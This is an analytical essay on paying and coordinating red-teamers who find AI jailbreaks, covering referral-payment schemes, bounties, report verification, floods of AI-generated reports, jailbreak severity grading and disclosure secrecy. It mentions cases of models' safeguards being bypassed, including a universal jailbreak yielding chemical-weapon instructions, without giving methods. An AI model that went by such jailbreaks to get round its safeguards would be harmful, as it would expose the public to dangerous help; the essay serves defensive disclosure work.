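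It is odd behaviour for Ana's contacts, but a dominant strategy has to be the best choice even when others behave oddly. Zheng and colleagues' impossibility result, in which protecting against fakes left no money to pay for forwarding, came from a model without a race, but adding a race doesn't remove the conflict between those two goals.

### What carries over to bounties

In the model, forwarding is harder to reward when each recipient becomes a rival, and people are more willing to forward once many others already know. The finder of a jailbreak starts out as the only person who knows, and so has little reason to forward it. If Ana were the only seed in the example above, she would earn $1,500 by telling nobody and about $112 on average by forwarding honestly. The scheme might work for people who receive a report from the sponsor, but it can't get the finder to hand one over.

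The race is also less even than in the model, where everyone who hears about a Bitcoin payment has a puzzle to solve and the same chance of solving it first. A finished jailbreak report already contains the answer, so the quickest or least scrupulous recipient has the best chance. The model better fits the race to adapt a known jailbreak to other companies' AI systems, because every recipient then has some work to do and may fail.

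Babaioff and colleagues use digital signatures to establish who told whom. Each person signs the payment record and names the next recipient, producing a "chain of custody" that later recipients can't shorten. A winner who left out the chain would have no valid claim to the fee. But a red-teamer can retype a jailbreak and submit it as an independent discovery, and the developer would have no record of who passed it on.

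### Letting each person decide how much to pass on

Chen and Li propose a lottery, so participants don't compete on speed. Each participant chooses how much of the prize to leave for the people they tell. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and the sponsor requires everyone to keep at least $100. Ana tells Ben and leaves him $900, and Ben tells Chloe and leaves her $800. If Chloe wins the draw, she gets $800, and Ana and Ben get $100 each. If Ben wins, he gets $900 and Ana gets $100. The sponsor always pays $1,000 in total, and participants who want a larger share can keep more without creating fake identities.

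Chen and Li define full propagation as everyone telling all their contacts and keeping only the minimum. They prove that this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own choice while everyone else keeps theirs. The main proof covers trees where everyone has at least three further contacts, the same networks as in their result about connected groups.

But full propagation is not a dominant strategy. Suppose 100 people end up in the draw, including Ana and three contacts of hers who will tell nobody. If she leaves them nothing, four of the 100 tickets pay her the full prize, and she earns $40 on average. If she leaves them $900, she earns $13 on average. If she had told nobody, the draw would have had 97 people and she would have earned about $10 on average.

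In these trees, telling a contact and leaving them none of the prize is always better for Ana than not telling them, but the news then goes no further. Chen and Li describe a second equilibrium in which one of the sponsor's contacts keeps the whole prize and the people she tells never forward the news. None of them can gain by changing alone. They would all earn more if they switched to full propagation together, but the rules don't make them do so.

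Chen and Li extend the result to other networks in which everyone has at least three "good friends". Ben is Ana's good friend if they know each other and every shortest route from the sponsor to Ben goes through Ana. If the sponsor tells both Ana and Carl, and both know Ben, Ben is nobody's good friend. Red-teamers who all know one another would probably fail the three-friend condition.

Chen and Li also ran simulations with random networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6, 10 or 14 connections each. The person they studied earned clearly more by keeping only the minimum than by keeping a larger share, but they assumed that everybody else was already keeping only the minimum. They point out one exception, which is that if the sponsor's message can reach a close-knit group only through one person, that person does best by leaving the group nothing. Such networks may be fairly common in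 red-teaming, although Chen and Li think they don't occur in reality. A private chat group with one outside contact would be enough.

A sponsor could use this lottery to divide the forwarding pool, but it can't replace the bounty, because a randomly chosen winner may not have found anything. Even with a lottery for the pool, a recipient could still claim the $25,000 by submitting the report first. The idea that the finder and the recipient can agree on a split themselves is more useful for bounties.

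### How bug hunters share findings now

Red-teamers who look for jailbreaks are a new group, and most of the evidence on sharing comes from bug hunters, who look for security flaws in ordinary software. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues surveyed 56 hunters about what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the answers, and interviewed 24. Only one hunter gets paid for each vulnerability, and one interviewee described the work as "first come, first serve". Hunters who submit a flaw that someone else has already reported often get nothing. The 159 hunters rated these duplicates among the five worst of 16 challenges.

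Wachs (2022), in *Making Markets for Information Security*, likewise notes that companies rarely reward a vulnerability that someone has already reported, even if they haven't fixed it yet. Duplicate reports therefore waste a good deal of effort. But *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a programme that pays only the first outsider to report a flaw, and finds that policies to reduce duplicates can leave the company worse off.

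Hunters share a lot despite these rules. Of the 24 people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 22 said that hunters often talk and exchange information, and five had found collaborators through professional contacts. But five said that community members don't always share useful knowledge. Much of what the interviewees described was advice, techniques and published reports. None of this shows that they would share a vulnerability that could still earn them a bounty.

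The interviews also confirm that hunters reuse other people's findings. Four interviewees said that hunters can sometimes reproduce a published report directly in other companies' programmes. One said that after a report comes out, "everyone will be trying to score the same issue on different programs". A forwarded jailbreak would give its recipients the same opportunity before the public had it.

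Teams avoid part of this problem because their members can share the reward. Piao (2025), in *Vulnerability Research & Bug Bounty*, summarises a University of Edinburgh study of Chinese bug hunting, which covered about 5,900 hunters and 85 programmes that let them register as teams. Around 46% of the hunters belonged to a team, and 87% of the teams had fewer than ten members. The largest team had 553 members and worked on 62 of the programmes.

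Team members were 2.47 times as productive as people who worked alone, but teamwork may not be the cause, because better hunters may be more likely to join teams or be invited. In interviews with 18 hunters, about 80% said teams help people learn, and 40% described leaders who ran their team much like a company. Teams shared both individual and team rewards, and their rules covered conduct and confidentiality.

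A team can therefore protect a member who shares a finding with the others. If a colleague submits it, the finder still gets a share, and a colleague who breaks the rules risks losing future income from the team. Independent red-teamers in a referral scheme would have neither protection. So the most natural recipients of a live report may be people who already share rewards with the finder, although telling them does little to spread the report beyond the team.

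Some bounty platforms also support less permanent partnerships. Bugcrowd has a feature for working on submissions together, and Piao notes that the platform lets hunters share bounties. In Bugcrowd's 2019 survey, 35% of hunters said they had worked with others and wanted to again, and another 50% said they were open to it. The company published these figures to promote the new feature, so they are weak evidence of what hunters do when a large reward is at stake.

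### How hunters respond to larger bounties

The evidence suggests that larger bounties mainly affect where skilled people direct their effort, rather than how generous they are with their findings. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for vulnerabilities in the most important systems went from $31,337 to $101,010. The data cover 957 vulnerabilities that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024.

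Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month, while the average payment for them rose from $5,064 to $13,017. The elasticity was 1.34, meaning a 1% rise in payment went with a 1.34% rise in reports, but this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 5.39). There was no significant change in two other Google programmes that kept their rewards the same. Wang and colleagues warn that outside events could still explain some of the increase.

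The number of new participants hardly changed, but experienced hunters found more high-value vulnerabilities, and the programme attracted a small group of very productive newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these newcomers may have switched from other companies' programmes, though they can't confirm this from their data.

The study doesn't cover sharing, but it suggests that the people best able to use a forwarded jailbreak report are probably also those who respond most to large bounties. Doubling a bounty from $25,000 to $50,000 doubles the finder's expected loss from forwarding a report even if recipients are no more tempted to compete for the bounty, and the loss rises further if they are. A fixed pool of forwarding payments would therefore buy fewer forwards as bounties grew.

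### Recording who found it first

The simplest way to protect a claim to the bounty is for the finder to submit the report to the developer and wait for a dated receipt before telling colleagues. If anyone else later submits the same jailbreak, the developer treats it as a duplicate and pays the finder, without having to work out who leaked the report.

The receipt has to be automatic, because a finder who had to wait weeks for the report to be validated couldn't forward it in time to be useful. Akgul and colleagues found that slow or missing replies were the hunters' worst problem. An independent register would also help with disputes. Some hunters suspect companies of calling a report a duplicate to avoid paying, and four interviewees said that being added to the original report reassured them. A coordination centre could confirm the date of the earlier report without revealing its contents.

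A finder who doesn't want to reveal the jailbreak yet could register a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the text that can't be turned back into it. This proves that the finder had that exact text when they registered it. But changing a single word produces a completely different fingerprint, so somebody still has to judge whether two reports describe the same flaw. The register would also need to require a complete report by a set deadline. Otherwise, people could register vague ideas early and claim the bounty when someone else made them work.

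A record of who found a vulnerability first protects the finder only if the developer agrees to honour it. Suppose six developers each pay $25,000 for a jailbreak, and the finder's prompt works on the first developer's model and has a 40% chance of working on each of the other five. The finder intends to claim every available bounty, but a colleague who receives the report has a 2% chance of claiming each one first.

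| | Expected loss per forward at the first developer | Expected loss at the other five | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded priority | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Only the first developer honours it | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| All six developers honour it | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Recording the claim with one developer therefore removes only a third of the loss in this example. The finder could submit the report to all six before telling anybody, but this takes time and leaves less for colleagues to do. It may also be impossible, since OpenAI's 2025 programme accepted only invitees and approved applicants.

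The developers could instead agree to recognise one another's dates. They would then have to decide who gets paid when someone else adapts the jailbreak. Recipients would have no reason to adapt it if the whole bounty always went to the finder, and finders would again have a reason to keep quiet if it always went to the adapter. A fixed split would leave enough to give both a reason to take part. Suppose Ben spends four hours, worth $300, adapting Ana's jailbreak for a second developer, with a 40% chance of winning $25,000. With an equal split, each can expect $5,000 on average, which leaves Ben $4,700 after subtracting the value of his time.

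This deal is most attractive to Ana if she couldn't have claimed the second bounty herself, perhaps because that developer hadn't admitted her to its programme. She then loses nothing there even if Ben keeps the whole bounty, and any share he gives her is a gain. Partners with different specialities may not be hard to find. Wachs analysed about 124,000 reports on the bounty platform HackerOne and found that hunters increasingly specialise in particular companies over time.

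Unfinished jailbreaks are harder to protect. Suppose Ana has a prompt that gets the model to answer four of the five questions in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme, and asks Ben for help with the last one. The programme might give her a smaller award for a partial success, but it reserves the full bounty for the first person whose prompt gets all five answered. A dated record would prove that Ana had most of the solution, but not that she deserved the full bounty. She and Ben would have to agree on a split before she showed him the prompt.

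Even with a perfect record of their claim, a finder may not be allowed to forward the report. OpenAI's 2025 programme put all prompts, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. A participant who recorded a claim and then told a colleague about the finding would not risk losing the bounty to that colleague, but would break the agreement.

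## Paying for findings nobody knew to ask for

A dated record can protect a finder's claim to a bounty, but only if a developer has promised one for that kind of flaw. Referral payments have the best track record on tasks the organiser could describe beforehand. The most famous example is the balloon contest behind Shi and colleagues' starter rule.

### Ten balloons

On 5 December 2009, DARPA, the American military's research agency, moored ten red weather balloons at undisclosed public places across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to report all ten locations. A team from MIT won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

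Members of the team describe their method in Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues (2010), *Time Critical Social Mobilization*. They set aside $4,000 per balloon and promised $2,000 to whoever found it, $1,000 to the person who had recruited the finder, $500 to that person's recruiter, and so on. In a chain of *r* people,

payment to the *k*th person = $4,000 ÷ 2^(*r* − *k* + 1)

A chain of four people cost $3,750, and the other $250 went to charity. The total never reaches $4,000, however long the chain.

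The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours. They belonged to 845 separate trees, the deepest with 14 levels. Even so, each person recruited only 0.8 others on average, so a typical tree had about five people. The team needed hundreds of starting points, which supports the earlier advice to tell as many people as possible directly.

Recruiting paid because each newcomer barely reduced the recruiter's own chance of winning. Suppose 1,000 people are looking and each is equally likely to find a certain balloon. If Ana recruits one more, her chance of the $2,000 falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001, which costs her a fifth of a cent. But she gets $1,000 if her recruit finds the balloon, and that 1 in 1,001 chance is worth about a dollar. Pickard and colleagues prove that, on this assumption, recruiting all one's friends is a Nash equilibrium, provided that nobody controls access to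 half the population. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* points out that a flat $4,000 for the finder might have discouraged people from spreading the word, because every recruit would have been only a competitor.

Participants could have used fake identities to increase their payments. A finder who reported a balloon through one invented recruit would have collected $3,000 instead of $2,000. Pickard and colleagues found no case where this succeeded, perhaps because the contest ended before anyone thought of trying it.

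False sightings caused much more trouble. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) counts 124 false reports out of 186. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* gives a worse ratio, with 30 to 40 accurate reports out of more than 200. The team had to filter the reports by hand. People who had seen the same balloon described its location in slightly different ways, whereas fake reports tended to repeat one description exactly. One report of a balloon in Florida came from an internet address near Los Angeles. A photo of a balloon over Brown University turned out to be a doctored copy of a picture from DARPA's website, according to Scientific American.

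Later contests fared no better. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) describes how attackers wrecked other people's work in a 2011 contest to piece together shredded documents, and how saboteurs impersonated the leading team in a 2012 contest to find people in five cities.

Balloon sightings were at least easy to verify. An attendant at each site handed out certificates, and teams could see on DARPA's website which of their guesses were right.

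The MIT scheme paid people for recruiting finders but not for spreading findings, and the team had good reason to keep the balloons' locations to itself. When one team accidentally published clues to a balloon in Scottsdale, Arizona, a rival worked out the location and added it to its own list.

### From balloons to unknown ideas

Organisers have also used halving payments when they couldn't describe the answer in advance. Duhaime, Bond and colleagues (*Recruiting Hay to Find Needles*, 2019) studied a website where anyone could propose ways to tackle climate change and the best proposal could win $10,000. Whoever referred the winner got $1,000, that person's referrer got $500, and so on.

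More than 36,000 people clicked on a referral link, and 351 of them joined. Of these, 57 (16%) wrote a proposal, compared with 1.6% of other members. Forty-two had heard of the contest from someone who was also a newcomer, and one of those 42 won the 2014 grand prize. The comparison is biased in the scheme's favor, since people who sign up through a link about a contest are probably keener than average. There was also no control group. But the results suggest referral payments can bring in good ideas from strangers.

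A sponsor could recruit red-teamers in the same way, by paying a referrer when the recruit's first finding proves genuine, but that still wouldn't get the finding to anyone else.

| | Balloon | Climate proposal | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor knows at the start | What it looks like and how many there are | The question | Perhaps nothing |
| How to check a report | Visit the site | Expert judges | Repeated tests, then a judgement of severity |
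| Who starts the chain of messages | The sponsor | The sponsor | The finder |

### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose Ana finds a kind of jailbreak that no developer has offered to pay for. She can describe it to a developer and hope for a reward, or ask for money first. Neither works well. As Arrow (1962) explains in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the value of information "for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and by then he has it for nothing.

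Arrow suggests that a buyer who can't inspect information before paying may base the price on the average value of such information in the past. If 15% of unseen reports are worth $25,000 to a developer and the rest are worthless, the developer would pay up to $3,750 for one. If Ana knows her report is one of the valuable ones and could get $5,000 for it elsewhere, she won't sell it to the developer. As sellers like her leave, the average value falls, the developer offers less, and more of the good reports disappear. *Conditional Recall* (2025) follows this process to its end, where only worthless information remains on sale.

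*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the same problem. In its model, a buyer can keep whatever the seller discloses without paying, so the seller discloses nothing. The paper's proposed remedy is a sealed computing environment in which two AI agents, one for each side, inspect the secret and bargain over it. The environment releases the secret and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if they don't.

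Suppose the jailbreak is worth $25,000 to the developer and $5,000 to Ana if she keeps it. Under the model's bargaining rule, she gets her $5,000 plus half of the remaining $20,000, or $15,000 in total. The guarantee holds only if the agents can judge the secret well enough and the secret is not so valuable that breaking into the environment is worthwhile.

Jailbreaks pose a further problem because the agents have to test them on the developer's model. If they use the ordinary service, the prompt passes through the developer's computers, where staff could read it. To avoid this, the developer would have to put a copy of the model inside the sealed environment, and it may not want to.

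Developers deal with the paradox by publishing a test and a price in advance. OpenAI's five biology questions, for example, let both sides recognise a jailbreak even though nobody knows beforehand how to find one. The finder still has to trust the developer to pay after seeing the jailbreak. Stephenson and colleagues cite the clockmaker John Harrison, who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea and then spent decades trying to collect the promised prize while officials kept changing the conditions.

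A published test also covers only what its designers thought of. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, and prompt injection 71%.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in March but left jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. OpenAI may pay for flaws outside the programme's listed categories, but it decides case by case and asks for a direct path to harm and a definite fix. Someone who finds a new kind of flaw therefore has to disclose it before knowing whether it qualifies. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the programme had rewarded six vulnerabilities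 and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The post suggests this is probably because OpenAI's systems are robust, but notes that outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

### Why the layered rules don't help the finder

Shi and colleagues' rules can't reward people for finding vulnerabilities nobody knew to ask about, because the rules take effect after someone has told the sponsor. Under the starter rule, with a $1,000 pool and four people in the first layer, each gets $125 if all four tell the same number of people. Ana, one of the four, gets $125 whether she found the jailbreak herself or heard about it from the sponsor.

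The sponsor could pay the finder $500 by putting her alone in the first layer. But the payments depend only on who told whom, so someone who reported an imaginary flaw would also get $500. A bigger pool would raise both payments equally.

### A bounty and a separate pool

The sponsor therefore needs to fund both a bounty for a verified finding and a forwarding pool for passing it on. Arrow's essay gives a reason to separate them. Once information exists, everyone who can use it should get it for no more than the cost of transmitting it. But if information is free, nobody has a reason to produce it, so the reward for producing it has to come from somewhere other than its users. In red-teaming, the bounty would pay for producing the finding and the pool would pay for transmitting it.

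The bounty has to be worth more to the finder than silence:

chance of acceptance × bounty − cost of reporting ≥ value of keeping the finding or selling it elsewhere

Suppose Ana has found a jailbreak she could sell for $5,000. Reporting it would take $300 worth of her time, and the report has an 80% chance of being accepted. The bounty must be at least $6,625 to match the sale on average. Persuading her to start looking takes a much larger bounty. If a search takes 100 hours at $75 an hour and succeeds one time in five, the bounty must be $47,250 for her to break even on average, even if she would never sell to anyone else.

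Sending in junk must also be unprofitable. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept one false report in 100. With a $25,000 bounty, each false report earns its sender $250 on average, and an AI model can write one for far less. Banning offenders doesn't help much. LWN reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, tried this and found that people could open a new account the next day.

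A refundable deposit of about $253 would remove the profit, and opening a new account wouldn't avoid it. Ana, who has an 80% chance of acceptance, would lose about $51 on average. The deposit in the Chinese HIV trial suggests that some genuine finders might still stay away.

Bounties have the same budget problem as a fixed fee per participant. A sponsor with $300,000 a year can't pay for a thirteenth finding at $25,000, and nobody knows beforehand how many flaws there are. Dividing a fixed sum among all the year's finders would have the same drawback as the equal split, since Ana would lose money by helping anyone else find something. The sponsor can avoid this by publishing a limit and paying for later findings from the next year's budget, though this causes some delay.

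The size of the forwarding pool must not depend on the bounty, or a dispute over the bounty would change what forwarders earn. The sponsor should open the pool only after the finding has passed a check. Ana's claim to the bounty must also be on record by then. The sponsor should open one pool per flaw, not one per report, because otherwise Ana could submit five variants of one jailbreak and earn from five pools.

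### Why measured contribution fails

Zheng and colleagues use measured work to protect against fake identities. This protection works only if the contributions credited to all of a person's identities can't add up to more than that person's real capacity. This condition holds for labelled pictures.

It doesn't hold for findings, because Ana can submit the same jailbreak under three names and each copy is complete. Suppose the sponsor uses the rule's usual settings (a pool of 100, a virtual capacity of 20 and β = 0.2), has told three people, including Ana, and credits ten units for a finding. If each of them submits one, each gets 20. If Ana also invents two recruits who submit copies of hers, she collects about 31.4 across the three identities. With ten invented recruits, she collects about 46.7.

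The sponsor could divide the credit for a finding among everyone who submits it. If Ana and Ben both submit the same jailbreak, each gets half. But if Ana submits it under three names, she gets three quarters, so using fake names becomes profitable again. The sponsor could instead credit only the first copy. That stops the fakes, but it turns the rule into an ordinary bounty, and everyone who receives the report afterwards has a contribution of zero.

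Both remedies also require the sponsor to recognise copies, which AI has made harder. A model can reword one jailbreak in dozens of ways, and two honest people with similar tools may send in nearly identical reports. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the project now gets very detailed duplicates, which he takes as a sign that AI helped write them.

Paying for measured contribution could still work for checking reports. If the sponsor hands out different reports and includes some with known answers, a person who does ten checks gets credit for ten, however many names they use.

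### The flood of reports

Checking reports has become the most overloaded part of the process. The evidence comes from bug bounties for ordinary software, where anyone can usually submit a report. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January to reduce the burden of bad ones. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounties in April.

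That month, the platform HackerOne also paused its Internet Bug Bounty because AI had sped up reporting so much that recipients couldn't sort through the reports and fix the flaws (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty programme. Markovic blames a surge of invalid AI-generated reports (*AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google had warned in March about reports of imaginary or trivial bugs (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

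But curl's experience changed within weeks, and by April Stenberg no longer considered junk reports a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% turned out to be real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI tools became common. Many of the others described ordinary bugs. In one week that month, curl received seven reports and confirmed one (Stenberg, 2026). *26th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes him as saying that by late May the project was getting more than one report a day.

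Ending the bounty may partly explain the drop in junk reports, but AI tools were improving at the same time, and curl had also changed how it took in reports. The figures do show that good reports kept coming without a bounty. People may be less willing to give away a jailbreak that they could sell, or that a wealthy company could easily pay for.

Most jailbreak programmes have so far avoided such a flood by admitting only invited or approved people, but this also shuts out the unknown finders a referral scheme is supposed to reach.

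### Who checks

Naroditskiy and colleagues propose that recruiters check the reports of the people they recruited, and pay a penalty if they pass on a false one. A recruiter will check if the cost is no more than the expected penalty, so

smallest penalty = cost of checking ÷ share of reports that are false

The reward must also make checking worthwhile. Under the MIT team's halving rule, the finder's recruiter gets a quarter of the total reward, so

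smallest total reward = cost of checking ÷ (¼ × share of reports that are true)

With an assumed cost of $150 for two hours' work, the results are:

| Share of reports that are true | Smallest penalty | Smallest total reward |
|---|---|---|
| One third, as with the balloons | $225 | $1,800 |
| 15%, as at curl | $176 | $4,000 |
| 90% | $1,500 | $667 |

The penalty has to be largest when nearly all reports are true, because recruiters then expect checking to be a waste of time. Naroditskiy and colleagues also prove that halving is the cheapest way to split the reward in their model. It gives the finder's recruiter a quarter at any depth, whereas any other split leaves some recruiter with less.

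The model assumes that checks are always right and that false reports are honest mistakes. It also requires a way to collect penalties, and a deposit would be enough. For jailbreaks, a bigger drawback is that Ana's recruiter may know nothing about the kind of attack she has found.

It is fairly easy to automate reproducing a jailbreak by having a program run the same prompt many times. The sponsor has to set the number of runs and the pass mark in advance. For prompt injection, OpenAI requires an attack to work at least 50% of the time. If reviewers try an attack ten times and require five successes, one that works 60% of the time will fail about 17% of the time, and one that works 30% of the time will pass about 15% of the time. More runs would reduce both errors.

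The Effective Altruism Forum post argues that a 50% success threshold is far too high, because one success may be enough to do harm. An attacker who tries a method 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success, even if the method works only 5% of the time. The sponsor might do better to record the success rate and base the bounty partly on it.

Severity is harder to settle, because a developer saves money by grading a flaw as minor and a finder gains by exaggerating it. Piao, Li and Woods cite earlier research in which bug hunters regularly complained about disputes over severity. LWN's account of curl's troubles includes the opposite complaint, that "every report is labeled critical". Someone who is paid the same whatever the verdict, such as a coordination centre, should therefore grade severity, using a published standard such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

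A government model for shared checking already exists for ordinary software. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, describes Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearing house that the White House announced in July. Gold Eagle validates findings for open-source projects and operators of critical infrastructure, and tries to keep participants from repeating one another's scans.

Checking reports centrally first would save a lot of work. Suppose 100 reports come in, 15 are valid, and a full check takes four hours. If every report goes straight to twelve developers, the developers spend 4,800 hours in total checking them. If a coordination centre checks all 100 first and each developer then spends an hour on each of the 15 valid ones, the total is 580 hours.

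The central check takes 400 of those hours. At $75 an hour, it costs $30,000, or $2,000 for each valid finding, which is twice the $1,000 forwarding pool in the earlier examples. A sponsor who budgets only for bounties and forwarding payments therefore leaves out a large expense, although automated tests should reduce it.

### When to pay for forwards

If the sponsor pays people to forward reports before they are checked, the reports spread faster, but most of the money goes to forwarding reports that turn out to be wrong. If 15% of reports are valid and each report has a $1,000 payment pool, the sponsor spends about $6,700 on forwarding for each valid report.

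The sponsor could let people forward reports immediately and pay them only if the reports later prove valid, which shifts the risk to the forwarders. If forwarding a report costs $50 of work and has a 15% chance of earning the reward, the reward must be at least $333 to cover that work. If a quick reproduction test comes first and 90% of the reports that pass it are genuine, $56 is enough.

It is probably best to reproduce the flaw before opening the pool, then grade severity while people forward the report. The affected developer should get the report immediately, since the finder has to submit it there to claim the bounty, but forwards to others should wait until the pool opens. The sponsor should also ignore the timing of any forward made before then. Otherwise Shi and colleagues' second rule, which pays more for early forwards, would reward people for forwarding a report before the flaw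 has been reproduced.

Even valid reports can arrive faster than maintainers can deal with them. *Policy Pulse* reports that Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software, had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities by July. Of those that had been reviewed, 90.6% were real. Several maintainers said they were badly short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They lacked the time to write fixes, so better checking would not have helped them.

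Large AI companies have more staff than a volunteer project, but a scheme that pays for every forwarded report could overload them too. Each developer could tell the sponsor how many new reports it can handle in a week, and the sponsor could pay for forwarding only that many, starting with the most severe. Holding reports back is also dangerous because, as Stenberg points out, attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws before they are fixed.

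## Who should be told, and by what route

Sending every report to everybody would take up developers' limited time and, more seriously, increase the risk that someone leaks an unrepaired jailbreak. Shi and colleagues designed their payout rules to reach as many people as possible, which makes sense for an advert. For a jailbreak, the sponsor has to decide who needs to know and how to reach them without telling too many others.

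### How each recipient adds to the risk

If each recipient leaks a report with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 1%, this is about 8% for 8 recipients and 33% for 40. The 1% is only an illustration, and some people are much less careful than others. If seven recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking and the eighth has a 20% chance, the total is about 25%, about the same as for 29 recipients at 1% each. The risk also grows with time. If 1% is the chance per month, the total over three months is about 21% for 8 recipients and 70% for 40.

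Under both of Shi and colleagues' rules, Ana earns as much for telling a careless contact as a careful one, and the second rule pays her more if she tells them quickly.

Whether to tell someone about a jailbreak depends on what they can do about it. Suppose six companies' models share a flaw, and attackers who knew about it would do $1 million of harm through each model. There is a 10% chance that attackers will find the flaw by themselves before anyone fixes it, and telling one more person or company adds a 1% chance of a leak. Telling another developer, who then repairs its model in time, prevents $100,000 of harm on average and adds at most $60,000 of expected harm from a leak, so the developer should be told. Telling a red-teamer adds the same risk, but a red-teamer can't repair any of the models, so the sponsor needs another good reason to tell them.

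Who should be told depends heavily on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own. If the chance were only 3%, telling even the developer could do more harm than good. AI tools that search for flaws raise this chance, which strengthens the case for telling every affected developer quickly.

### Secrecy in the severity scale

Anthropic treats secrecy as part of a jailbreak's severity in its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it published in July 2026. The scale is for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The grader adds up scores for four things:

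- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak gets zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum score if it is already public. A leak can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity level even though the technique hasn't changed. A jailbreak known to forty vetted red-teamers would presumably score somewhere in between. Graders can raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if nobody can fix the flaw soon, but they can't lower it.

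Secrecy affects only one of the four scores, so a secret jailbreak that gives experts substantial help with many kinds of attack is still serious. A secret technique may also be easy for others to find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Anthropic's draft allows for this by also giving full marks to a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public. But a developer that scores flaws in its own models may be tempted to treat a jailbreak as hidden just because the finder has signed a secrecy agreement.

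Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is in the style of CVSS, the usual severity score for software flaws. The system is still a draft, and the industry may settle on something different.

### The case against secrecy

Keeping a jailbreak secret leaves other developers exposed if their models share the flaw, as they often do. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared four models under the same conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A fix known only to the most careful company may therefore do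 little to protect the public. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard of defences that other developers already use, which suggests that weaker developers could gain as much from hearing about defences as about jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that permanent secrecy hides the true risk from governments and the public. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to understate how serious testers' findings are. They may even ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known flaw could help someone sue for negligence. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with partly redacted evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

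Too much secrecy can also cause leaks. A finder who can't get a developer to respond may sell the jailbreak or post it publicly to force a fix.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, so the leaderboard and the essay are not independent, and both essayists are red-teamers who would benefit from freer disclosure. But anyone can check the contract terms they criticise. They also agree that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media before developers fix it is dangerous. They want a secrecy period that ends, and permission to tell other affected developers and governments before it ends.

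### What each recipient can do with a report

Affected developers should be told first, because only they can repair their models. They need the full prompt and a precise description of where it worked. Longpre and colleagues found that developers want to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached it through a website, an API or another company's product, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. If several developers' models have the same flaw, the developers should ideally all be told at once, because when one changes its safeguards, an attacker who notices may be able to work out what the change blocks and try it on the other models.

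A developer can sometimes respond to a report quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a method that Amazon researchers used to get past the model's cyber safeguards. In under three weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The developer of an open-weight model can repair only future versions, because it has no control over copies people have already downloaded.

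Before a flaw is fixed, vetted red-teamers can find out which other models have it. This needs only a few people with the right skills and access. After the fix, they can look for variations that get past the new safeguard. Many more people could help with this, and a leak does less damage by then, so a sponsor who wants many red-teamers to learn from a jailbreak could wait to circulate the report widely until every affected developer has fixed the flaw.

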